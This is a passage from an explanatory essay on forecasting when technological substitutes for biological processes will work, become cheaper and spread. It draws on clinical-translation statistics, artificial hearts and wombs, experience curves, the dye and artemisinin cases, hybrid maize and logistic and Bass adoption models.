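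The last stage is the hardest to pass. About four in five of the treatments that reached a human study went on to a randomised trial, but only one in eight of those won approval. Approval rates were 0% for mental disorders, 1% for circulatory diseases and 20% for cancer, although the figures for mental disorders and cancer come from just 16 and 15 treatments. Ineichen and colleagues warn that their sample probably favours fields where something had already worked. Projects also do not always go through the stages in order. In 31% of cases, the first animal experiment appeared after the first human study.

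Most of these records concern drugs, whereas artificial organs are devices. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 studies of injury treatments in small rodents, found that 20% led to human trials. It could classify the outcomes of 100 therapies, and only 17 of those were devices or other physical treatments. Of the 83 drugs, three were new drugs that regulators had approved for the use tested in rodents.

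The wait is much longer when measured from an earlier stage. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* summarises work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, which found that only a quarter of prominent laboratory discoveries with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after twenty years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) showed that three studies had arrived at the often-quoted figure of 17 years for research to reach patients by measuring different parts of the process. One study added up averages from separate studies of different stages, including an average that replaced a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

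Adding up stages can also make a forecast too long, because stages overlap. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) traced seven medical advances from the point where researchers had defined what they would test to widespread introduction in Britain, which took between 18 and 49 years. In screening for swellings of the aorta, the body's main artery, one study ran from 1984 to 1991, but the next trial began in 1989, so the paper counted five years for that stage rather than seven. For amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, large trials began after six years, and the other seventeen years went on reviews and policy. A forecast of when a substitute will work should therefore give a much earlier date than a forecast of when it will be in routine use.

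### A heart by Valentine's Day 1970

In 1963 prominent researchers told the US Congress that they could develop an artificial heart if they had more money, according to the National Academies' *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*. The National Institutes of Health launched a programme the following year, with the goal of testing a total artificial heart in a human by 14 February 1970. *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices* links this confidence to the space programme, which seemed to show that large budgets and firm targets could overcome technical obstacles.

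The programme is a good case for applying Ineichen and colleagues' figures, although they weren't available in 1964. Counting from that year, the median times would predict first human use in 1969 and approval in 1974, if the project succeeded at all.

Surgeons met the first target, which required only a test in a human, ten months early. On 4 April 1969, in Houston, Domingo Liotta and Denton Cooley replaced a dying man's heart with a mechanical one. It supported him for 64 hours until he received a donor heart, and he died about a day and a half after the transplant, according to CBS News.

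The second date is thirty years too early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the heart now sold as the SynCardia in 2004, and only as a bridge to a transplant. The forty years to approval are longer than the slowest approval in Ineichen and colleagues' data. The match for 1969 also depends partly on the choice of starting year. The history *The Total Artificial Heart* recounts that Vladimir Demikhov kept a dog alive for five and a half hours with a mechanical pump in 1937. Counting from that experiment would have given 1942 for the first human use.

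Assist devices also developed slowly, even though their task was easier. Michael DeBakey first put one in a patient in 1963, and in 1966 a patient recovered and went home after ten days of support. The FDA did not approve an assist device as a bridge to transplant until 1994, according to *Current state-of-the-art of device therapy for advanced heart failure*.

Forecasts from inside the field were too optimistic even when few stages seemed to remain. In 1972 the head of the federal programme, Lowell Harmison, expected the nuclear-powered heart to be ready to be considered for human testing by the end of the decade, but no patient ever received one. The Institute of Medicine's *The Artificial Heart* (1991) predicted that a patient would receive the first fully implantable, long-term assist device in 1992. Only one stage remained, but the first implant took place in Germany in 1999, seven years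 later than predicted.

A list of stages also leaves out the risk that funding will stop. The federal heart institute cancelled four five-year contracts for a total artificial heart in May 1988, during their first year, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*.

### Artificial wombs

The artificial wombs now in development are meant to do much less than the egg-to-birth machine Haldane imagined. They would support babies born before about 28 weeks until their lungs and other organs can cope with the outside world. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that it had kept fetal lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks. Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* reports that several members of the team joined Vitara Biomedical in 2019, and that the company had raised $100 million by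 2023.

By then the researchers had tested the system on about 300 lambs. MIT Technology Review's *Everything you need to know about artificial wombs* (2023) reported that Alan Flake, the surgeon who led the work, said in June 2023 that Vitara might ask the FDA for permission to begin human testing that September or October. The FDA held a two-day meeting of outside advisers that September. The advisers could not authorise a trial, and at least a few wanted more animal studies first, according to Freethink's *Artificial wombs for preemies move closer to human trials*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An artificial womb for preemies?* (2024) reported that Vitara raised another $50 million in 2024 to continue development.

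The artificial womb looks more like dialysis than like an artificial heart. Oxygen and nutrients reach a fetus through the umbilical cord, so the machine can stay outside any patient's body. It also has to last for weeks rather than years. A version being tested in Perth doesn't need a pump, because the fetus's heart drives the blood through it.

A trial of an artificial womb is hard to justify because incubators and ventilators already save many premature babies. The FDA would have to be confident that babies in the device would do at least as well, since a baby who might have lived with ordinary care could die in the trial. Asimov Press' *To Be Born in a Bag* adds that premature infants differ physiologically from animal fetuses, so tests on 300 lambs are weaker evidence than they might seem.

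In 2026 the fetaLife team in Barcelona reported 21 days of support in sheep, and survival for 13 months after birth with good neurological development, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). The Philadelphia lambs had spent up to a week longer in the bag, although El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026) calls the Barcelona result the longest preclinical result so far. The Barcelona team still needs €8 million for the clinical phase, which it hopes to begin in late 2028 or early 2029. Matt Kemp, who leads the Perth project, thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2036 to 2041 at the earliest, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026).

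Nine years after the lamb results, none of these teams has announced that a human trial is under way, and a forecast has to account for that wait. Suppose that half of all projects eventually reach a human study, and that these successful projects have a constant chance of reaching one each year, with a median wait of five years. After nine years, about 29% of the eventual successes would still be waiting, along with all the failures. The chance that a project still waiting will eventually reach a human study is then 0.5 × 0.29 / (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5), or about 22%, down from 50% at the start.

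That is too pessimistic for a field with several active teams and a trial in preparation. A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of a first human trial by the end of 2031 at 60%. In Ineichen and colleagues' data, only one in ten of the treatments that reached humans were approved, but 20% may be reasonable for a device that has already worked in hundreds of lambs. If half of the approvals come within five years of the first trial, the chance of approval by the end of 2036 is about 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6%, and somewhat more if the trial starts early. The Barcelona team's date for its first trial could still be sensible, because a randomised trial and a regulator's approval would have to follow.

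## Estimating when it will be cheaper

A substitute that works may still cost several times as much as the biological process it would replace. To estimate when the two costs will meet, a forecaster needs to know how far apart they are today and how fast each is falling. The usual tool is the experience curve, the rule that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. It is also called Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aircraft production.

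### From the curve to a date

The formula for the curve is *C* = *aX*^(−*b*), where *C* is unit cost, *X* is the number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how steeply cost falls. The learning rate, *L* = 1 − 2^(−*b*), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time *X* doubles. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

Suppose the substitute now costs *R* times as much as the incumbent, its cumulative output doubles every *D* years, and the incumbent's cost falls by a fraction *i* each year. After *T* years, the substitute's cost has been multiplied by (1 − *L*)^(*T*/*D*) and the incumbent's by (1 − *i*)^*T*. The two are equal when *R*(1 − *L*)^(*T*/*D*) = (1 − *i*)^*T*. Taking logarithms gives

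*T* = ln *R* / [−ln(1 − *L*)/*D* + ln(1 − *i*)].

The time to cost parity depends on how fast the gap closes. If the incumbent is improving at least as fast as the substitute, the gap doesn't close and parity never comes.

In this example, a substitute costs 8 times as much as the incumbent and its output doubles every two years. Once that growth has been steady for a while, cumulative output also doubles every two years. The table shows how the date when the substitute becomes cheaper depends on the other two inputs.

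| Learning rate | Incumbent's yearly improvement | Years to parity | Rise in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 1,200-fold |
| 20% | 3% | 26 | 7,200-fold |
| 10% | 1% | 49 | 22 million-fold |
| 10% | 3% | 94 | Over 100 trillion-fold |

The last column matters as much as the dates. If the substitute starts with 0.01% of a market that isn't growing, its output can rise only 10,000-fold before it supplies everybody. With a 10% learning rate and an incumbent improving 1% a year, the substitute would supply the whole market after about 27 years and still cost 2.6 times as much as the incumbent. Despite the 49-year forecast, it would never become cheaper unless something other than experience lowered its cost.

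### Who buys before parity

The formula assumes that output keeps doubling, which requires someone to buy the substitute while it is still more expensive. Suppose the incumbent costs $1 per kilogram and the substitute starts at $8, with output of 1,000 tonnes a year. In the 20-year case, buyers or subsidisers initially pay about $7 million extra a year. The extra cost peaks at about $130 million in the seventeenth year, when the substitute is only about 40% more expensive but far more of it is sold. The total extra cost is about $1.2 billion, most of it in the second decade.

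*Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) models competition between a new industry and an established one. A new industry whose costs start at ten times its rival's makes heavy losses, which put off the investors it needs to expand and learn. It usually fails unless it finds customers who will pay a high price. Plastics, for example, replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell, which were expensive, before they replaced glass, metal and wood. An earlier working paper, *Technological Shift* (Robinson, 1979), describes the same problem from the investor's side. A process needs capital and operating experience to become efficient, but it has trouble raising capital until it is efficient.

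A forecaster should therefore list the possible buyers by what they pay now. An $8 substitute has already reached price parity with any $8 incumbent. But if the buyers at that price want only fifty tonnes a year, cumulative production will soon stop doubling.

Robinson also compared the costs at which the old and new technologies eventually level off. These costs differ by powers of ten between computers and people doing sums by hand, but are probably close to equal between machines and people picking fruit. Wages therefore determine whether fruit-picking machines are cheaper, and mechanical harvesting spread slowly and only where wages were high.

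### Parts that do not get cheaper

A single learning rate can hide costs that are not falling. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) separated the costs of solar and wind power into components. The cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm both fell by about 12% a year from 1990. Wind turbines became 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall, possibly because bigger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while the cost of solar power will keep falling, to about $8 in 2050.

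For a substitute made by living cells, the cost that is hardest to reduce could be the sugar the cells eat, because the price of sugar depends on farming and has little to do with how many fermentation tanks a company has built. Suppose that sugar accounts for 50 cents of the $8 in the example and never gets cheaper. The substitute then takes 31 years to reach parity instead of 20. If the sugar costs $2, the substitute never reaches parity, because the incumbent costs $1.

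Experience can also lower the cost of some parts of a technology worldwide and of others only locally. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) makes this distinction for machines that split water to make hydrogen. A factory's savings may reach customers everywhere, while an installation crew in one country learns little from a crew in another.

### How well the curve has predicted

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the method on past data for 51 products, from beer to transistors. They used six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then made the same forecasts with a simpler rule, that costs fall by the same percentage every year. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though it used the actual figures for later output, which a real forecaster would have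 to guess.

The two methods gave similar answers because output had usually grown at a fairly steady rate. When output grows steadily, a fixed saving per doubling amounts to a fixed saving per year. The methods give different answers when growth slows, or when a government asks whether buying more of a product will make it cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stressed that the data do not establish that higher output causes the savings, because a lower price also leads people to buy more.

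The same work gives a formula for the forecast error. If a product's cost varies randomly around its trend by a fraction *σ* each year, and the forecaster estimates that trend from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error *t* years ahead is about *σ*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*), measured in logarithms of cost. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second, which grows faster, comes from error in the estimated trend.

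The 20-year forecast can then be expressed as a set of probabilities. If *σ* is 10%, somewhat more than for the typical product in the data, and the record covers twenty years, the chance that the substitute is cheaper is about 14% in year 15, just under half in year 20 and 87% in year 30. With a five-year record, the chance is 24% in year 15 and 75% in year 30. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) had already shown how to use this method to estimate the chance that one technology will outperform another. The calculation treats the incumbent's price as known, so the true range is wider.

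These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. Lafond and colleagues took their data from experience curves other researchers had published, and kept only products that had clearly improved. They suspect that the traditional figure of 20% per doubling comes from the same kind of selection. Even among the products they kept, the learning rate ranges from about 5% for wind turbines to 40% for acrylic fibre, with solar panels at 23% and polyester fibre at 28%. A forecaster with no data on a new substitute should try the whole range before settling on 20%.

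According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, forecasts that extended past trends predicted the cost of renewables quite well, while the large models that climate researchers use to combine energy and economics greatly overestimated it. They still call the best method of forecasting costs "an open question", because forecasts based on time and those based on output will diverge once solar and wind stop growing exponentially.

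Forecasts of output are improving too. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to 120 mature technologies and found that the forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when use had reached only 5% of its eventual level. A twofold error in cumulative output is one doubling, which would move the parity date in the example by about two years. However, most substitutes that are still far from parity have not yet reached 5% of their eventual use.

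### From falling prices to a rising share

Falling prices alone can produce an S-shaped adoption curve. Suppose that whenever the substitute becomes 1% cheaper relative to the incumbent, the ratio of its sales to the incumbent's rises by about *s*%. Economists call *s* the elasticity of substitution, and it is high when buyers care about little except price. If the relative price falls at a constant rate *m*, the sales ratio grows exponentially at the rate *sm*, so the substitute's share of combined sales follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

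The takeover time is then ln 81/(*sm*), because the sales ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. In the 20-year example, *m* is about 0.10, so takeover lasts about 14 years with an elasticity of 3 and 29 years with an elasticity of 1.5. If buyers would split their purchases equally at equal prices, then with an elasticity of 3 the substitute reaches 10% of the market about seven years before price parity, while it still costs twice as much.

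The same reasoning explains one way the substitute's market share can reach a ceiling. If its price stops falling at 20% above the incumbent's, an elasticity of 3 gives it about 37% of the market. The elasticity is the weak point of this estimate because nobody can measure it before there are sales. It may also rise as buyers' contracts expire, or fall when only reluctant buyers are left.

### Costing a plant that nobody has built

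When a product has no sales or production record, a forecaster can use techno-economic analysis, which estimates what the product would cost to make in a plant that hasn't been built. Engineers design the plant on paper, price the equipment, estimate how much material, energy and labour it would need, and divide the yearly cost by the yearly output. Suppose a fermentation plant would cost $200 million to build, investors need 10% of that back each year, and running the plant costs $30 million a year. If it makes 10,000 tonnes a year, the product would cost $5 per kilogram.

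That $5 depends on every input. If the microbes produce half as much as the engineers assumed and the running costs stay the same, the product costs $10. Analysts also often assume that the plant is the *n*th of its kind rather than the first, so its builders have learned from earlier ones. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) explicitly uses the experience curve to account for this learning, and counts the learning rate as a source of uncertainty. With a 20% learning rate, the tenth plant costs 48% as much as the first, so a published cost for the tenth plant applies only after someone has paid for nine more expensive ones.

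Such an estimate is conditional and contains no dates, but readers often mistake it for a forecast. They read "it could cost $5 per kilogram if these inputs are achieved" as "it will cost $5 by 2035". The cost studies of cultivated meat are conditional in the same way. To get a date, a forecaster has to estimate when each condition will be met. If the yield, the price of the plant and the price of sugar each have a 70% chance of reaching the assumed level by 2035, and the three are independent, the chance that all three will do so is 34%.

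The analysis is more useful for identifying obstacles to lowering the cost. For example, it can show that the sugar alone would cost more than the existing product, so cheaper tanks would not be enough to make the new process competitive. Once a first plant exists, its builders can replace the assumed figures with measured ones and apply an experience curve to the parts that are likely to get cheaper.

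### Two dyes

Two German dyes show how much the time to a competitive product can vary, even when the same industry makes both from coal tar. Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann synthesised alizarin, the red dye in madder root, in 1868. A cheaper process followed in 1869, and the raw material was readily available: anthracene, a part of coal tar with few other uses. In Britain, William Perkin's works made one ton of alizarin paste in 1869, 40 tons in 1870 and 220 tons in 1871. The price of the synthetic dye fell from 270 marks per kilogram in 1869 to 9 marks in 1886, or about 18% a year. Madder growing had collapsed within roughly a decade of the first sales.

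Indigo took much longer. Adolf von Baeyer had made it in the laboratory by 1880, but the German company BASF did not sell a competitive synthetic indigo until 1897, after spending about 18 million marks. One of Baeyer's routes started from toluene, and coal-tar distillers did not produce enough of it to meet the world's demand for indigo. BASF succeeded with a route that started from naphthalene, which was cheap and plentiful.

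In 1897 indigo plants still covered about 7,000 square kilometres, mostly in India, and yielded about 19,000 tonnes of dye. By 1914 natural production had fallen to about 1,000 tonnes, so once synthetic indigo was competitive, it took over almost as quickly as alizarin had. The experience curve would not have helped in 1880, because there was almost no synthetic output to double. A forecaster who expected indigo to repeat alizarin's success would have been more than a decade too early, but could have seen the risk of a delay by making a simple estimate of the toluene required.

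The indigo planters responded to competition by hiring chemists to improve extraction and bringing in a higher-yielding plant from Java, while the price of indigo roughly halved in about a decade. Farmers can also keep improving an incumbent for decades without any new threat. In Lafond and colleagues' data, a measure of performance in milk production rose by about 2% a year over 78 years, although output grew by less than 1% a year. For an incumbent like this, a yearly rate of improvement is a better guide than a saving per doubling. The forecaster should also test a higher rate for the years when the substitute becomes a serious rival.

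### Artemisinin

Artemisinin, the basis of the leading malaria drugs, comes from sweet wormwood. ETC Group's *Artemisinin & Synthetic Biology* (2014) reports that about 100,000 farmers were growing the plant in 2014. Artemisinin's price has fluctuated widely. KAZU, a Californian radio station, reported that it jumped between 2003 and 2004 from just over $100 a pound (a little over $220 a kilogram). A factory that could make the drug in any season looked like an obvious improvement.

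Jay Keasling's laboratory at Berkeley first put wormwood and yeast genes into bacteria. The discovery of another gene in 2006 let the team make small amounts of artemisinic acid in yeast (Medical Xpress, 2013). The company Amyris raised the yield 15-fold, and the French drugmaker Sanofi developed a process that uses light to convert the acid into artemisinin. Sanofi began commercial production in April 2013, according to PATH, a global health organisation. *French drugmaker delivers first semi-synthetic malaria drugs* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports that the first deliveries, made the following year, were enough for 1.7 million treatments.

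Sanofi's factory could make almost 60 tonnes of semi-synthetic artemisinin a year, about a third of what the world needed, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. But Sanofi made none in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance*. KFF's *Market Forces Negatively Affect Prospects For Increased Role Of Semi-Synthetic Artemisinin* reports that Sanofi was selling the factory, after the Gates Foundation had spent $64 million on developing the technology.

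The obstacle was the low price of the plant extract. ETC Group, which campaigns against synthetic biology, put the semi-synthetic product at $350 to $400 a kilogram on a not-for-profit basis. By the time the factory was running, wormwood artemisinin sold for less than $250, close to its price before the jump. Anyone who compared the factory's expected cost with the peak price would have wrongly forecast parity, even if they were right about the yeast.

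The gap was small compared with the earlier example. A learning rate of 20% would have closed the gap between $375 and $250 in fewer than two doublings of cumulative output, if the extract's price had not changed. Buying the factory's full output would have cost about $7.5 million a year more than buying the extract. But drugmakers could choose the cheaper ingredient, and no one committed to paying the difference for long enough.

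The substitute may itself have pushed the incumbent's price down. The head of Artemiflow, a company planning a rival process, told FairPlanet that the announcement of the semi-synthetic route alone had cut the market price significantly. He had an interest in saying so, and farmers can also cause a glut by planting more after a shortage, even without competition from yeast. In either case, the *i* in the parity formula is not a steady 1% a year for a crop like this. It is safer to compare the substitute's cost with the low end of the incumbent's price cycle, because a factory has to stay in business when prices are that low.

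Most artemisinin still comes from wormwood, and one country produces 97% of the artemisinin in global health supply chains, according to PATH's *Semi-synthetic artemisinin for malaria treatment*. Since 2022 PATH has argued for a mixture of plant-derived and semi-synthetic supplies, citing supply security as well as price. A forecast of the semi-synthetic drug's return should therefore include how much health agencies would pay to avoid the next shortage.

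## Fitting a substitution curve

Once a substitute has been on sale for several years, its own record is usually the best guide to how fast it will spread. A forecaster can plot the share of the job it does each year, fit a curve and extend it. The usual method, from Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), needs only those yearly shares. It estimates the speed of substitution well but is much weaker at estimating how far the substitution will go.

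### From an S-curve to a straight line

Let *f* be the substitute's share, from 0 to 1. In Fisher and Pry's model the share grows at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = *kf*(1 − *f*),

where *k* is a constant. While the substitute is rare, its share grows by a fraction of about *k* each year. By the time it does half the job, that fraction has fallen to *k*/2. Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *f*) and integrating gives

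ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *kt* + *c*.

The quantity in square brackets is the ratio of the substitute's share to the incumbent's, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. A forecaster can therefore calculate this logarithm for each year, fit a line to the points and read *k* from the slope. The line crosses zero when the two shares are equal. Since the ratio rises 81-fold during a takeover, the takeover time is ln 81/*k*, or about 4.4/*k* years.

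*The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, lists the model's three assumptions. First, many technical advances are contests between two ways of meeting the same need. Second, the new way often replaces the old one completely. Third, the substitute's percentage growth is proportional to how much of the old technology is left, and the constant *k* does not change once the substitution has begun. The assumption of complete replacement causes the most trouble in forecasting because it sets the ceiling at 100% before anyone has looked at the data.

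Fisher and Pry tried the model on seventeen substitutions, many of them synthetic materials replacing natural ones. All seventeen followed the curve, as Mercure (2012) notes in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, but their speeds varied widely. The fitted takeover time was under ten years for detergent replacing soap and nearly sixty for synthetic fibres replacing natural ones. These cases are weak evidence that substitutions usually finish, because a list of substitutions already well under way leaves out those that stalled.

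The same curve describes the spread of a disease. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, derive it by assuming that the population is fixed, that any two people are equally likely to meet, that each meeting carries the same chance of passing on the innovation, and that nobody who adopts it gives it up. None of these assumptions holds exactly for farmers or factories. A steadily falling price can produce the same curve without any imitation, so a good fit does not show what is driving the substitution. The cause matters to the forecast because a price can stop falling for reasons that never appear in the share data.

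### Hybrid maize, state by state

Fourteen years before Fisher and Pry, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves without assuming that they all ended at 100%. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) examined American farmers' switch from ordinary maize, which pollinates freely in the field, to seed that breeders made by crossing inbred lines. The hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more. This was one plant replacing another rather than a machine replacing an organism, but few substitutions have such good records. Griliches had the percentage of maize land planted with hybrids for each state and year.

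He summarised each of 31 states with three numbers. The origin is the year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling, the slope is *k*, and *L* is the ceiling itself. With a ceiling in the model, the straight line becomes

ln[*f*/(*L* − *f*)] = *kt* + *c*.

Griliches found the ceiling *L* by eye, plotting the data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points lay roughly in a line. He then calculated the slope from the data between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. Dividing 4.4 by his slopes gives the takeover times below.

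| State | Year at 10% of ceiling | Takeover time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 6.4 years | 91% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 10.2 years | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 years | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 years | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 years | 80% |

North Dakota's farmers started nearly nine years before Georgia's, but they switched more slowly and their ceiling was lower. Tennessee and Georgia had the same ceiling, but Tennessee took almost 50% longer to approach it. Ranking the states from fast to slow would have hidden these differences. The study remains the classic example of separating a substitution's speed from its extent.

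Griliches gave each number its own economic explanation. The origin depended mainly on suppliers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, because a plant suited to one growing season may do badly in another. Seed companies went first to the places where concentrated corn acreage promised the most profit. Southern farmers seemed slow to adopt hybrids partly because nobody offered them good ones until the mid-1940s.

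The slope depended on how much farmers gained by switching. A 20% improvement adds eight bushels an acre where the old yield was forty, but only three where it was fifteen, and a farmer with more land in maize gains more in total. The old yield and the maize acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in slope between states.

The ceiling depended on how many farmers would gain from hybrid seed. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, estimated it at about 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were so low and erratic that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

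Suppose the gain from switching is normally distributed across a region, with a mean of $4 an acre and a standard deviation of $5. Switching then pays on about 79% of the land, which is the ceiling on adoption. If breeders raise the average gain to $8, the ceiling rises to about 95%.

In 1957 Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid maize at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi. By 1960 he expected the South to settle at about 70 to 80%, and warned that ceilings were "not unique or constant" and would change with better hybrids. Today practically all American maize grows from hybrid seed. Griliches was explaining differences between states and called his curves "a summary device", so it would be unfair to call the early ceilings failed forecasts. But they show that a ceiling estimated while a substitution is still in progress can become badly outdated.

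He also noticed that a curve for a mixed area rises more slowly than the curves for its parts. Minnesota as a whole had a takeover time of 5.6 years, while the three districts he fitted there took between 3.2 and 4.4 years. A forecaster who applies one district's speed to a continent will therefore predict too early a date.

### The same data with different ceilings

Suppose a substitute does 1% of the job at the first reading and 2% two years later. With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of the ratio rises from −4.60 to −3.89, so *k* is about 0.35. The takeover time is 12.5 years, and the share reaches 50% about 13 years after the first reading.

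With a ceiling of 30%, the same readings give a *k* of 0.36 and a takeover time of about 12 years. The substitute reaches half its ceiling, or 15% of the job, after about nine years. The table also includes a ceiling of 10%.

| Years after first reading | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 20 | 92% | 29% | 10% |

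The forecasts for ceilings of 100% and 30% differ by a tenth of a percentage point in year four and by more than sixty points in year twenty.

Three exact readings determine a logistic curve, but hardly any statistics on a new product are accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and an error that small in the third reading can greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the share in year four is 3.8%, the implied ceiling is 20%. If it is 3.9%, the ceiling is 40%. If it is 4.0%, the share has doubled twice and there is no sign of a ceiling.

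### How early fits go wrong

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. Early growth is almost purely exponential, so the first readings give plenty of information about *k* but very little about the ceiling. After the midpoint, the reverse is true.

Fits to early data also tend to err in one direction, usually placing the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. Forecasters who fitted such curves to oil production have repeatedly announced that the world peak was near, while production kept rising.

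Sandberg and colleagues also tested the method on 500 simulated data sets, each with five noisy readings from before the midpoint of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the error in a single data set can be far larger and the test excluded ceilings above 2.

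Two older studies support this. In 1994 Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted curves to tens of thousands of simulated data sets and tabulated the errors. The estimated ceiling was more uncertain when the data were noisier or covered less of the curve. In 1997 the marketing researchers Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien found that estimated ceilings for new products were often close to the level reached in the last year of data, and tended to rise as they added later years. This is a bias towards ceilings that are too low, unlike random noise, which can push an estimate either way.

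Better data would not always help, because early users may differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks in a population where a tenth of the people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The outbreaks had different settings, but their case numbers followed the same curve for 18 days before separating sharply. Similarly, sales to enthusiasts may be almost useless for predicting what people who have so far refused to buy will do.

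Early growth may not even be exponential. In *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2019) examined the early growth of 885 mobile handsets, 126 car models, 2,672 phone apps and 6,399 scientific fields. A power law fitted between 74% and 99% of the items in each group better than an exponential or logistic curve did. Under a power law, use grows in proportion to a fixed power of the time since launch, so it rises sharply at first and then more slowly than it would under an exponential.

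If the substitute in the example went on sale two years before the first reading, a power law through the two readings gives a share of 4% in year six, while the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling gives nearly 8%. The handsets and cars mostly replaced other handsets and cars, so the pattern may not hold when a whole technology replaces an organism. Still, the pattern is a reason to check how a forecast changes if early growth slows sooner than expected.

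The factor-of-two accuracy that Wagenvoort and colleagues found for early forecasts is less encouraging than it sounds, because a factor of two is the difference between a ceiling of 40% and one of 80%. They also studied mature technologies, whereas a forecaster with early data does not yet know whether the substitute will mature.

### Working with an unknown ceiling

The best remedy is to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve, and Griliches's explanation suggests how. The forecaster lists the parts of the job, asks which buyers would gain by switching in each, and adds up their shares. If a new protein works only in processed foods, which use 40% of the total, and a quarter of those buyers would lose by switching, the ceiling is 30%. The forecaster then needs the share data only to estimate the speed and date of the substitution, which can be estimated from them much better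 than the ceiling can.

Some forecasters trust a logistic fit once the share has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues accept this rule only when independent evidence fixes the ceiling. Without that evidence, the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling to tell whether the share has passed a third of it, and an early estimate of the ceiling may be several times too low.

When there is little outside evidence, it is safer to fit the line for several ceilings and give each a probability. Suppose the forecaster assigns probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the example's ceilings of 100%, 30% and 10%. The chance that the share exceeds half the job in year twenty is then 30%, and the chance that it exceeds a quarter is 70%. The three forecasts average about 42%, but this is a poor summary because none of the curves comes near it.

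Fitting the ceiling to early data usually gives one that is too low, while Fisher and Pry's method automatically sets it to the highest possible value. To partly correct the low estimates, Modis suggested repeating the fit with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues similarly advise treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth began to slow sharply almost at once. Neither correction gives an upper bound, so forecasters still need outside evidence for one.

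Another option is to forecast only the next few years. In the example, the forecast share in year four is between 3.6% and 4.0% under all three ceilings, which is precise enough for a food company negotiating a two-year supply contract. A farmer taking out a twenty-year loan still needs an estimate of the ceiling.

### When to use another model

A logistic curve has no beginning. If the share is zero it stays at zero, so the Fisher–Pry model can describe a substitution only after somebody has started to use the substitute. The marketing scientist Frank Bass dealt with this in 1969 by adding people who buy without following anyone else. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give his equation as

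d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*),

where *F* is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought, *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures imitation. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the logistic one. Sales peak (ln *q* − ln *p*)/(*p* + *q*) years after launch, which is nine years if *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.4.

The Bass model is the better choice for a durable product with a known launch date and little or no sales history, because the forecaster can borrow *p* and *q* from similar products. It counts first purchases, so it suits tractors better than margarine, which people buy repeatedly. Later versions add prices, repeat purchases and successive generations of a product. All versions need an estimate of the eventual number of buyers, which serves as the ceiling.

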